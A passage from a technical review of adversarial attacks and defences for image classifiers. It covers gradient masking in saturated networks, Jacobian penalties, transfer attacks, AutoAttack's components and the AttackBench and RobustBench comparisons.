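| with the saturation penalty | 97.0%, 94.4% | 95.2%, 94.6% | 99.3%, 98.5% |

The saturated networks beat those trained on FGSM images, even though their own training included no adversarial images. Nayebi and Ganguli also tried stronger attacks, all of which used the gradient of the targeted cross-entropy. Gradient descent sometimes failed to produce the target label after 30 million steps, for example when turning a 3 into a 7. For most pairs of classes, L-BFGS did not succeed within 1,000 iterations.

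To explain this, they measured how much the output probabilities change when the image changes slightly. The saturated networks' probabilities were flat over long distances and changed abruptly between classes. However, flatness is a poor measure of robustness, because the enlarged four-pixel classifier is just as flat around the grey image and its nearest boundary is no further away than before.

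Brendel and Bethge (2017), in *Comment on Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, trained their own networks with the same penalty. In the saturated sigmoid network, more than 98 per cent of the entries of the cost gradient were exactly zero, and the rest were sixteen orders of magnitude smaller than in an ordinary network. Every entry was zero for 97.9 per cent of the images, so FGSM left them unchanged. It succeeded on 62 per cent of the remaining images.

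They then computed the gradient in a more stable way. For the sigmoid network, they reduced the gain, the factor that multiplies each sigmoid's input, so that the neurons were no longer completely flat. They used the resulting gradient for an ordinary FGSM step and showed the altered image to the original network. In the ReLU network, they found that the softmax had saturated, so they scaled down the last layer instead. The table gives accuracy on MNIST:

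| Network | Unaltered images | Ordinary FGSM | FGSM with a stable gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| sigmoid, ordinary training | 98% | 2.5% | not needed |
| sigmoid, saturated | 97.2% | 96.6% | 1.7% |
| ReLU, ordinary training | 98.7% | 0.2% | not needed |
| ReLU, saturated | 98.1% | 98.0% | 8.4% |

The attack with the stable gradient still follows the training cost. The sigmoid case also differs from distillation, because saturated hidden neurons flatten the logits as well. By the chain rule, every path from a pixel to a logit passes through the slopes of the hidden neurons. A sigmoid with an input of 20 has an output that single precision rounds to 1, and software that computes the slope as the output times 1 minus the output then gets 0. If all the neurons in a layer are in this state, the computed derivatives of every later quantity are zero:

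| Saturated part | Training cost | Targeted cost | Probabilities | Logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| softmax | zero | not zero | zero | not zero |
| hidden layer | zero | zero | zero | zero |

DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack would therefore have no advantage over FGSM against a fully saturated hidden layer, since they would also need a repaired gradient.

Brendel and Bethge acknowledge that, without the original code, they couldn't be certain that the same attack would defeat the original networks. They used only FGSM and did not repeat the long targeted attacks. Softmax saturation alone can't explain why L-BFGS failed on the original ReLU network, because the targeted cost keeps its gradient. Either the hidden layers were flat too, or the software lost the gradient by taking the logarithm of a rounded probability. Still, the fall from 96.6 to 1.7 per cent on a close copy leaves little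 reason to believe the robustness claimed for the originals.

Gradient masking doesn't explain everything in the original paper. Nayebi and Ganguli noticed that their networks had a few very large weights and many near zero, and argued that such weights protect even a linear classifier against FGSM. The cost gradient of a linear classifier with two classes has the right signs unless it underflows, so this protection can be real. But it depends on the norm used to limit the attack. Suppose the margin is 1 and its gradient is either (6, 0, 0, 0) or (3, 3, 3, 3), which have the same length. An attacker who changes all the pixels equally, as FGSM does, needs a change of 1/12 per pixel when the gradient is spread out and 1/6 when it is concentrated, so concentrating the weights doubles the resistance. An attacker who changes only one pixel needs 1/3 when the gradient is spread out and 1/6 when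 it is concentrated, so the resistance is halved.

### Penalising the cost gradient or the Jacobian

A defender can also penalise the derivatives directly during training. In 2017 Ross and Doshi-Velez proposed adding the squared length of the cost gradient, ‖∇L‖², to the training cost. In *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*, Jakubovitz and Giryes instead penalised the Frobenius norm ‖J‖ of the Jacobian of the logits. This norm is the square root of the sum of the Jacobian's squared entries.

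They justify this with DeepFool's formula, which gives the distance to a boundary as the margin divided by the length of a difference between two rows. The squared length of such a difference is at most twice the sum of the two rows' squared lengths, and that sum can't exceed ‖J‖². So, as long as the boundaries are nearly flat,

distance ≥ smallest margin / (√2 ‖J‖).

In the four-pixel example, ‖J‖ is √42, or about 6.48, and the bound is 0.109. The true distance is 0.167.

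The two penalties respond in opposite ways when only the scale of the logits changes. The table gives the values that a computer would obtain in single precision at the grey image:

| Weights multiplied by | Training cost | Length of ∇L | ‖J‖ | Distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.65 | 0.167 |
| 1 | 0.41 | 1.68 | 6.48 | 0.167 |
| 200 | 0 | 0 | 1,296 | 0.167 |

A network can reduce the penalty on the cost gradient to zero by becoming extremely confident. This also lowers the training cost on images it classifies correctly, but it doesn't move the decision boundary or make the network more robust. Shrinking the logits reduces the Jacobian penalty, also without moving the boundary, but raises the training cost. To keep both the training cost and the Jacobian penalty low, the network needs large margins and small derivatives, which together increase the distance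 from images to the boundary.

Jakubovitz and Giryes applied the penalties in a second phase of training, after ordinary training had finished. They compared them with adversarial training and with Hein and Andriushchenko's cross-Lipschitz penalty, which adds up the squared differences between all pairs of Jacobian rows. The table gives the average length of DeepFool's change as a percentage of the image's length, with accuracy on unaltered images in brackets:

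| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 20.67 (99.08%) | 1.21 (88.79%) | 0.61 (59.64%) |
| adversarial training | 22.38 (99.03%) | 1.23 (88.88%) | 1.23 (60.67%) |
| cost-gradient penalty | 23.43 (99.25%) | 1.43 (88.56%) | 0.76 (62.55%) |
| cross-Lipschitz penalty | 29.03 (98.64%) | 2.08 (88.91%) | too slow to run |
| Jacobian penalty | 34.24 (98.44%) | 3.42 (89.16%) | 1.55 (59.20%) |
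| Jacobian penalty and adversarial training | 36.29 (98.00%) | 6.03 (88.49%) | 3.34 (60.38%) |

The Jacobian penalty did best of the single defences on all three datasets, and adding adversarial training improved it further. The penalty alone also gave higher accuracy than the other single defences under FGSM on MNIST and CIFAR-10. A defender might have expected a penalty on the cost gradient to protect better against FGSM, since FGSM follows that gradient.

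Part of the Jacobian penalty's effect is probably to shrink the logits. On MNIST, the average norm of the Jacobian fell by a factor of 4.4, from 0.14 to 0.0315, but DeepFool's distance grew only by a factor of 1.7. If DeepFool's linear formula is roughly right, the margins must have shrunk too. On CIFAR-10, raising the penalty's weight from 0.5 to 2 increased the distance from 3.42 to 4.83 per cent but lowered accuracy by almost 3 percentage points. Raising the weight further, to 5, reduced both the distance and the accuracy.

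The table calls for caution because DeepFool can give distances well above those that stronger attacks find, and the theory behind the Jacobian penalty relies on the same assumption of flat boundaries as DeepFool. The comparison with adversarial training is also weak. In a separate MNIST test of training on DeepFool images, raising their share of each batch from 10 to 50 per cent reduced the distance from 23.73 to 18.74 per cent, below the distance with no defence. Jakubovitz and Giryes did not test their networks with PGD or compare them with networks trained on PGD images.

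### The exception on MNIST

The ranking changed when Jakubovitz and Giryes attacked the networks with JSMA, altering one pixel per step. On CIFAR-10 the Jacobian penalty was still the best of the penalties. On MNIST it was better than the cross-Lipschitz penalty but worse than the penalty on the cost gradient, even though JSMA is itself based on the Jacobian.

Their explanation is that the Jacobian penalty aims to increase the L2 distance to the nearest adversarial image, whereas JSMA tries to keep the number of changed pixels low. By this argument, the penalty should work better against DeepFool and FGSM, which spread small changes over many pixels, than against JSMA.

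This explains why JSMA is a hard test for the Jacobian penalty, but not why the cost-gradient penalty did better against it, since that penalty is also a sum of squares and so is tied to L2 in the same way. The norm also doesn't explain why the order was different on CIFAR-10. When Jakubovitz and Giryes penalised the Jacobian of the layer before the logits instead, the MNIST network resisted JSMA better but FGSM and DeepFool worse. The choice of layer therefore affects how well a penalty works against each attack, even when the norm is the same.

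### Images made on another network

An attacker who cannot use a network's gradient can compute the gradient on a different network and try the altered images on the defended one. Such transfer attacks also test for gradient masking, because they do not depend on the defended network's gradient. Carlini and Wagner used a transfer attack as a second way to break defensive distillation, with images that another network misclassified with high confidence.

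Adam, Duvenaud and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples*, looked for what determines whether an attack transfers. They took a LeNet trained on MNIST and inserted autoencoders, small networks that compress their input and rebuild it, at three points: before the first layer, after the first convolutional layer and after the second. Switching each one on or off gives eight arrangements. They made adversarial images for the arrangement with all three on and tested them on the others. They also computed the cosine between the arrangements' output gradients:

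| Autoencoders switched on | Cosine | Transfer, iterative FGSM | Transfer, Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| after the first layer | 0.190 | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| after the second layer | 0.219 | 1.6% | 0.3% |
| after both layers | 0.249 | 1.4% | 0.3% |
| at the input | 0.648 | 19.3% | 77.5% |
| at the input and after the first layer | 0.728 | 22.3% | 89.2% |
| at the input and after the second layer | 0.773 | 23.1% | 95.9% |

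The correlation between cosine similarity and transfer was 0.997 for both attacks, but this is weaker evidence than such a high value would usually be. It is based on six arrangements of one network that fall into two clusters, those with an autoencoder at the input and those without. Almost any property that separates the clusters would correlate strongly with transfer.

A better test is to control the angle. Adam and colleagues trained pairs of LeNets so that their gradients were either parallel or perpendicular. The median transfer rate was about 92 per cent for the parallel pairs and 17 per cent for the perpendicular ones. A follow-up, Adam, Smirnov and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Adversarial Example Transferability Using Gradient Regularization*, used 20 pairs for each relationship and added pairs with opposite gradients. The two figures in each cell are the transfer rates in the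 two directions:

| Training goal for the gradients | Iterative FGSM | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|
| none (average cosine 0.21) | 26.8%, 31.1% | 4.4%, 4.8% |
| parallel | 72.0%, 74.1% | 69.6%, 68.7% |
| perpendicular | 11.7%, 13.3% | 2.3%, 2.2% |
| opposite (average cosine about −0.9) | 43.5%, 48.7% | 45.6%, 49.3% |

Making the gradients perpendicular roughly halved the transfer rate, but making them opposite increased it. This surprised Adam and colleagues, who had shown that if the gradients are exactly opposite and equally long, no small step along a combination of the two can lower both networks' confidence. They suggest that the gradients were not opposite enough, or that the attack moved the image so far that the local gradient no longer mattered. Their setting for iterative FGSM supports the second explanation, because an ε of 1.0 is no limit when pixel values run from 0 to 1. The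 angle between the gradients is therefore a guide to transfer when the attack stays near the original image, which it did not in these experiments.

Perpendicular gradients also offer little protection against an attacker who knows both networks. Adam and colleagues point out that the attacker can follow the average of the two gradients, and they estimate that this doubles the size of the change needed. Measured by L2, the change grows only by a factor of √2, or about 41 per cent, because the average of two perpendicular vectors of equal length is shorter than either by that factor.

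Both papers describe their results in terms of the input-output Jacobian, but the follow-up uses only one row of it, the gradient of the true class's probability. In each network, that row is a negative multiple of the cost gradient, so the angle between two networks' rows equals the angle between their cost gradients. Adam and colleagues say they work with the output because it is "notationally more convenient".

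The length of the gradient matters as well as its direction. In a separate experiment in the follow-up, Adam and colleagues paired networks whose output gradients had length 0.1 with others whose gradients had length 7. Images made on the networks with small gradients fooled those with large gradients 76.8 per cent of the time, against 14.3 per cent in the other direction. When the lengths were 0.1 and 0.5, the rates were almost equal. Adam and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a defence report the length of its gradients, because a small gradient can defeat FGSM and give a false sense of security. Their transfer results suggest that a small gradient can sometimes also reflect real resistance, since the transferred images were made without using that gradient.

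When the autoencoder defence used a randomly chosen arrangement, images made for the undefended LeNet fooled the defended network 14 per cent of the time. But when Adam and colleagues ran the Carlini-Wagner attack on the randomised network itself, the attack succeeded 98.4 per cent of the time, because an attack with many steps encounters all the arrangements in turn. They expected a network of 25 or more layers to have too many arrangements for this to happen, but did not test one.

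### Both penalties together

Liu and colleagues designed their 2022 defence partly to resist transferred images. It penalises the Jacobian and, selectively, the input gradient, using images with random noise added. In their theoretical argument, they claim that the distance to the boundary, in the linear approximation, is at most ‖J‖². This is false, because dividing the weights of the four-pixel classifier by 100 makes ‖J‖² equal to 0.0042 but leaves the distance at 0.167. Even if the claim were true, an upper limit on the distance would be a reason to make the Jacobian larger. The lower limit that Jakubovitz and Giryes derived does support a penalty.

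Liu and colleagues still include defensive distillation in their comparisons, but they write that the defences that remain unbroken are based on adversarial training. They criticise adversarial training for the amount of computation it needs and for its weakness against transferred images. "Unbroken" here means that later attacks have lowered the reported accuracy only slightly. MultiTargeted, for example, lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network by less than 2 percentage points, whereas an attack using a stable gradient reduced the saturated sigmoid network's accuracy to almost zero.

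## AutoAttack and large comparisons of attacks

Defences such as defensive distillation and saturation looked robust because their designers tested them with attacks whose gradients had vanished. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack in 2020 as a minimal test for new defences that doesn't require choosing settings. It combines an attack on the training cost, two attacks on the logits and one that uses no derivatives, so a defence that disables one attack may still fail against the others.

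### Four attacks in one test

AutoAttack consists of:

- APGD on the cross-entropy, where APGD (Auto-PGD) is projected gradient descent with automatic step sizes
- APGD on a cost called DLR, which Croce and Hein built from the logits, with a separate run for each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes
- FAB, which steps towards class boundaries, with a separate run for each of the same nine classes
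- Square, a random search that sees only the network's scores and may query it 5,000 times

Each run of APGD or FAB has 100 iterations. An image counts as fooled if any of the four attacks succeeds, so accuracy under all four together can be lower than under the best single attack.

### Automatic step sizes

PGD with a fixed step size can get stuck in a cycle. Suppose the cost is highest when a pixel's value is 0.53, and the attack starts at 0.5 with sign steps of 0.1. The attack moves the pixel to 0.6, then back to 0.5, and repeats this until the iterations run out.

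APGD starts with a step of 2ε and decides at certain checkpoints whether to halve it. With 100 iterations, the checkpoints come after iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step in either of two cases:

- Fewer than 75 per cent of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the cost.
- The step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the highest cost found so far has not risen since.

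After halving the step size, APGD returns to the best image it has found. It explores the permitted region with large early steps, then refines the result with smaller ones. Each move also includes a quarter of the previous move, a technique called momentum.

Croce and Hein compared APGD with fixed steps on 43 networks trained to resist L-infinity attacks. Every attack had 100 iterations and five restarts. The table gives the average accuracy that remained, using the fixed setting that most often worked best:

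| Cost | PGD with momentum, step ε/4 | APGD |
|---|---|---|
| cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| logit margin | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| DLR | 50.47% | 48.53% |

Choosing the step size automatically lowered average accuracy by 1 to 2 points, whichever cost the attack used. Changing from cross-entropy to a cost based on logits lowered it by 4 to 5 points. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) points out that a faster PGD also speeds up test suites like AutoAttack.

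### A cost that ignores the scale of the logits

DLR stands for difference of logits ratio. If z_(1), z_(2) and z_(3) are the three largest logits in descending order, then

DLR = −(z_y − highest wrong logit) / (z_(1) − z_(3)).

The attacker tries to increase this value. It lies between −1 and 0 while the predicted label is correct and becomes positive when the predicted label is wrong.

At the grey image of the four-pixel example, the logits are 3, 2 and 1, so DLR is −(3 − 2)/(3 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying the weights by 200 gives −(600 − 400)/(600 − 200), which is again −0.5. The factor cancels at every image, so the gradient of DLR doesn't change either. At the grey image it is (−1.25, 2.25, −0.5, −0.5) at both scales, whereas the computed gradient of the cross-entropy falls to zero at the larger scale. Adding a constant to all the logits also doesn't change DLR, because the numerator and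 denominator are both differences of logits.

The logit margin isn't invariant to scale, but multiplying the logits by 200 only makes its gradient 200 times longer. Sign steps ignore that length, so in practice scale is a reason to avoid cross-entropy but not a reason to choose DLR over the margin. The DLR gradient differs in direction from the margin's because DLR's denominator includes the logit of the third class. In the example, a step along the DLR gradient darkens pixel 4, which lowers the logit of C, although B is the class closest to overtaking A. Moving in a straight line along this gradient changes the label to B at an L2 distance of 0.178, compared with 0.167 along the margin's gradient.

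Croce and Hein nevertheless found DLR more dependable. They report that, on individual networks, attacks using the margin left accuracy up to 21 points higher than attacks using DLR, and never more than 5 points lower.

The targeted version, for a target class t, is

−(z_y − z_t) / (z_(1) − [z_(3) + z_(4)]/2).

The denominator includes the fourth logit because the target class may have the third-largest logit. In that case, with the original denominator, the cost of a correctly classified image would always be −1 and its gradient would be zero.

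### Results on 49 defended networks

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks without random components. It found a lower accuracy than the defences' own papers had reported on all but one of them. The difference was more than 10 points on 13 networks and more than 30 points on eight. The table shows the accuracy that each component left on some of the networks where they disagreed, with the network of Mądry and colleagues for comparison:

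| Dataset and defence | Cross-entropy | Targeted DLR | FAB | Square | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, new training cost | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10, neural level sets | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial interpolation | 71.40% | 37.54% | 38.99% | 66.88% | 36.45% |
| CIFAR-10, bilateral adversarial training | 69.62% | 29.73% | 29.10% | 66.77% | 26.93% |
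| CIFAR-10, k-winners-take-all | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |
| MNIST, kernelized mapping | 30.50% | 0.00% | 0.01% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |

The scale of the logits explains the result for the neural level sets network. Almost every entry of its computed cost gradient was zero, and PGD on the cross-entropy became much more effective when Croce and Hein divided the logits by a constant.

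The k-winners-take-all defence makes the network's outputs jump as the image changes, so a derivative at one point is a poor guide to the outputs for nearby images. FAB didn't fool the network on any additional images. Square did best because it needs no derivative. A longer run of Square, with 10,000 queries and ten restarts, lowered accuracy to 8.0 per cent on 500 images.

Of the 49 networks, targeted DLR alone gave the lowest accuracy on 33, Square on nine and FAB on five. On the other two, targeted DLR and another component both reduced accuracy to zero. Cross-entropy was never the best. Targeted DLR was always within 12 percentage points of the best component, while cross-entropy was up to 89 points behind. Square, which uses neither kind of derivative, was the best or joint best on all nine MNIST networks.

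Cross-entropy did better than untargeted DLR against defences with a random component, whose output can change from one run to the next. Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients for each step and tested nine combinations of network and limit. Cross-entropy gave lower accuracy on all nine, for example 11.69 per cent against 15.88 per cent on one network. Their explanation is that raising the cross-entropy keeps lowering the network's confidence in the true class. An image that is only just mislabelled may get its correct label back on the next run.

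### Equal iterations for each cost

AutoAttack gives targeted DLR nine runs and cross-entropy only one, so the count of 33 networks to none isn't a fair comparison of the two costs. In the fairer comparison, with five restarts each, untargeted DLR left the lower accuracy on at least 21 of the 43 networks, and cross-entropy on at least 19.

DLR reduced accuracy by up to 85 points more than cross-entropy did, while cross-entropy's advantage never exceeded about 5 points. Average accuracy was 54.00 per cent under cross-entropy and 48.53 per cent under DLR, but eight networks account for the entire gap. On the other 35, the two cost functions were equally effective on average. Someone who tests an ordinary adversarially trained network therefore gains little by replacing cross-entropy. On the network of Mądry and colleagues, cross-entropy left an accuracy of 44.56 per cent and untargeted DLR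 left 46.03 per cent. Only the targeted version of DLR was more effective than cross-entropy, leaving 44.28 per cent.

The network from bilateral adversarial training, a variant that also alters the training labels, shows how the cost and the step size interact. The table gives its accuracy under plain PGD with 100 iterations and five restarts:

| Cost | Step ε/10 | Step ε/4 | Step 2ε |
|---|---|---|---|
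| cross-entropy | 69.63% | 69.10% | 61.03% |
| logit margin | 66.49% | 65.86% | 56.71% |
| DLR | 54.84% | 49.01% | 35.15% |

With a step of ε/4, changing the cost from cross-entropy to DLR lowers accuracy by 20 points. Raising the step to 2ε lowers it by another 14, although the attack still differentiates the same cost. If the step is changed first, it lowers accuracy by 8 points and the change of cost then lowers it by 26, so the size of each effect depends on the order. Croce and Hein suspect that defences of this kind make the cost so irregular that huge steps work as a kind of informed random search. On most other networks, a step of 2ε did worse than the smaller steps.

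*Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* reports that, compared with using one loss, accuracy was an average of 1.05 points lower when cross-entropy was combined with the margin loss in one run, and 1.39 points lower when cross-entropy was combined with the DLR loss.

### Imbalanced gradients

Four of the eight networks that produce the gap come from defences that *Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) examined for a different problem. The gradient of the logit margin is the sum of a term that raises the highest wrong logit and a term that lowers the true class's logit. If the two terms point in opposite directions and one is much longer, the longer one determines the step, even when the other would lead to a wrong label.

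Their example has two classes and a single input, which starts at 0 and can move by at most 2. Near 0, moving right lowers the true class's logit quickly and the rival's slowly. The margin attack therefore moves right and stops at +2, where the label is still correct. An attacker who followed the rival's logit alone would find the adversarial input at −2. No gradient is zero, so the usual checks for gradient masking would not detect the problem.

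To measure imbalance in a real network, Ma and colleagues take the pixels where the two terms have opposite signs. They add up the absolute margin derivatives separately for the pixels that each term dominates, then divide the larger sum by the smaller. A ratio near 1 means the two terms are balanced. Ma and colleagues found high ratios on several defences and named label smoothing as a major cause. Label smoothing trains a network to give the wrong classes a little probability instead of none.

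They then ran 20-step PGD on CIFAR-10 with each term separately. On a network with standard adversarial training, each term alone did worse than the full margin. On four networks with high ratios, raising the highest wrong logit alone did better than using the full margin. Cross-entropy gave nearly the same results on these four networks as lowering the true class's logit alone, which suggests that the true-class term dominated cross-entropy.

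The margin decomposition attack starts each run with only one of the margin's two terms, then switches to the full margin. It alternates the starting term from restart to restart. On 6 of 17 defences, it reduced accuracy to more than 2 points below the level reached by the best single attack in the comparison. Replacing the cost gradient with output derivatives doesn't solve this problem, because the margin is also computed from outputs. The attack gives the rows of the Jacobian different weights at different stages.

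### Trying every rival class

An attack that maximises the margin can also fail by following the wrong rival class. Gowal and colleagues illustrate this with one input and three classes. Moving the input right brings the first rival's logit closer to the true class's, but never above it within the permitted limit. Moving it left allows the second rival's logit to overtake the true class's. PGD moves in whichever direction increases the margin from its starting point. If half of the permitted starting points lead right, two random restarts find a misclassification only 75 per cent of the time. MultiTargeted, which gives each rival its own restart, always finds one in this example.

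Cross-entropy has the same weakness. In a linear classifier, cross-entropy and the margin are convex functions of the image, so they can have several local maxima in the permitted region. The difference between two logits is linear, so gradient ascent can't get stuck below its maximum. In Gowal and colleagues' trials with random three-class linear classifiers, ordinary PGD always succeeded when each of the two wrong classes could be made to score higher than the true class. When only one could, it succeeded 92.39 per cent of the time. The problem therefore gets worse as a classifier improves, because fewer wrong classes can be made to score higher than the true one.

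MultiTargeted needn't use more computation, because an attacker can divide a fixed number of restarts among the rival classes and skip the least likely ones. Gowal and colleagues acknowledge that one can construct cases with nonlinear networks where ordinary PGD does better.

AutoAttack uses the same idea in its nine runs of targeted DLR. In 35 of 36 cases outside MNIST, these runs reduced accuracy more than untargeted DLR with five restarts did, with a difference of up to 12.5 points. Part of this advantage may come from the larger number of runs.

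The choice of rival class seems to matter less for ranking networks than for measuring their accuracy. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) studies images that survive 10 steps of PGD but not 200. It ranks 42 networks by an indicator of this later failure. Using one fixed rival gave almost the same ranking as using the strongest rival at each point, with a rank correlation of 0.996.

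### AttackBench

Researchers who introduce an attack usually choose the networks, settings and number of iterations used to compare it with other attacks. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) tested 20 attacks under common conditions, using 102 implementations from six software libraries and the original authors' code. They ran the attacks, all untargeted, on five CIFAR-10 networks and four ImageNet networks, including one undefended network for each dataset.

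Each attack could use at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image, or 1,000 steps for an attack that needs one of each per step. The software counts the passes and keeps the smallest successful change, even if the attack later moves away from it. Attacks that keep the change within a fixed size limit, such as PGD, run repeatedly with different limits to find the smallest one at which they succeed. These runs share the 2,000 passes.

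The score, called optimality, compares each attack with the smallest change that any of the attacks found for each image. To compute it:

1. Plot the network's accuracy under the attack against the perturbation limit, and do the same for the best known changes.
2. Find the limit ε₀ at which the best known changes reduce accuracy to zero.
3. Measure the area under each curve up to ε₀, and subtract it from the accuracy on unaltered images multiplied by ε₀.
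4. Divide the attack's result by the result for the best known changes.

Suppose the smallest known changes for five correctly classified images have lengths 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.9. Then ε₀ is 0.9, the area is 0.40, and the difference is 0.50. An attack whose changes are all 50 per cent longer has an area of 0.51 and a difference of 0.39, so its optimality is 0.39/0.50, or 78 per cent. An attack that always matches the best known change scores 100 per cent.

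The table gives the two best attacks for each norm, with their average optimality on CIFAR-10:

| Norm | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | σ-zero (98.4%), FMN (85.3%) | σ-zero, FMN |
| L1 | PDPGD (93.2%), APGD (90.9%) | APGD, PDPGD |
| L2 | DDN (92.9%), APGD (92.9%) | DDN, targeted APGD |
| L-infinity | targeted APGD (97.6%), APGD (97.5%) | targeted APGD, PDPGD |

DDN adjusts the direction and length of the change to the image separately, and PDPGD is another gradient method for finding small changes. Members of the AttackBench team also developed σ-zero, FMN and DDN, so independent tests of the L0 and L2 rankings would be useful. AttackBench's list of attacks includes JSMA, but JSMA is not among the six implementations in the L0 results.

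The best attacks don't all differentiate the same function. σ-zero uses the gradient of the logit margin, targeted APGD uses that of the DLR loss, and the original APGD code uses that of the cross-entropy. Under L-infinity on CIFAR-10, the original and targeted versions of APGD were 0.1 points apart on average. They differed by at most 2.8 points on each of the four defended networks, and each version was ahead on two. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss, because the targeted version also divides its passes among several classes.

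Cinà and colleagues instead attribute the success of the top attacks to how they take steps. Nearly all of them rescale the gradient, so its length doesn't determine the step size, and none of the first-place attacks uses a fixed step size. The low scores also come from both kinds of attack. Under L2 on CIFAR-10, the weakest results include the one-step gradient method, which uses the training cost and scores 37.9 per cent, and Foolbox's version of DeepFool, which uses the outputs and scores 40.6 per cent. On average, they used only about 60 and 510 of the 2,000 available passes, respectively.

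One of the CIFAR-10 networks uses the k-winners-take-all defence. Under L-infinity, FAB and DeepFool scored below 1 per cent on it, while APGD with the cross-entropy scored 93.2 per cent. This reverses the pattern on saturated networks, where attacks on the logits succeed and the cross-entropy fails. FAB and DeepFool calculate the distance to a boundary from the local slope, so they can fail badly when the outputs jump. Under L-infinity, APGD uses only the signs of the gradient, and it tries many points.

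### The same attack from different libraries

Two implementations of the same attack can differ more in their results than two different attacks do. On one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the L2 version of the basic iterative method scored 95 per cent with the Foolbox library's implementation and 0.7 per cent with the ART library's.

Restarts explain some of these gaps. They make an attack stronger when computation is unlimited, but can weaken it when the number of passes is limited. APGD under L1 on CIFAR-10 scored 90.9 per cent with its original code but only about 26 per cent with ART's. ART restarts the attack five times by default and the original runs it once, so ART's version used up its passes before it could try smaller limits.

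Some implementations of FAB and the Carlini-Wagner attack differentiate two logits separately instead of differentiating their difference. This doubles the backward passes per step, so the attack can take fewer steps with a fixed number of passes.

The largest gap between implementations that use different costs is for APGD on ImageNet. The version in AdvLib, a library by two of AttackBench's authors, uses DLR by default and scored 95.9 per cent under L2 and 97 per cent under L-infinity. The original code, with cross-entropy, scored 36.2 and 39.1 per cent. The cost is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because the basic iterative method scored 98 per cent under L-infinity on the same networks, and its published form also uses cross-entropy. To find out how much the cost contributes, a tester would have to change only the cost within one implementation.

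### RobustBench

*RobustBench* (2020) is a public leaderboard that ranks defended networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack. It covers L-infinity and L2 attacks with fixed limits on the size of the perturbation. In July 2026, *VanillaBench* (2026) still described it as the most widely used standardised benchmark of adversarial robustness, but criticised it for not including undefended networks for comparison.

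A fixed test lets researchers compare defences by the same standard, but it also lets them tune their defences to the test. A network can resist attacks that use AutoAttack's loss functions and step rules but still be vulnerable to a better attack. RobustBench therefore also accepts results from attacks designed for a particular defence, especially when there are signs in AutoAttack's output that it has overestimated the network's robustness.
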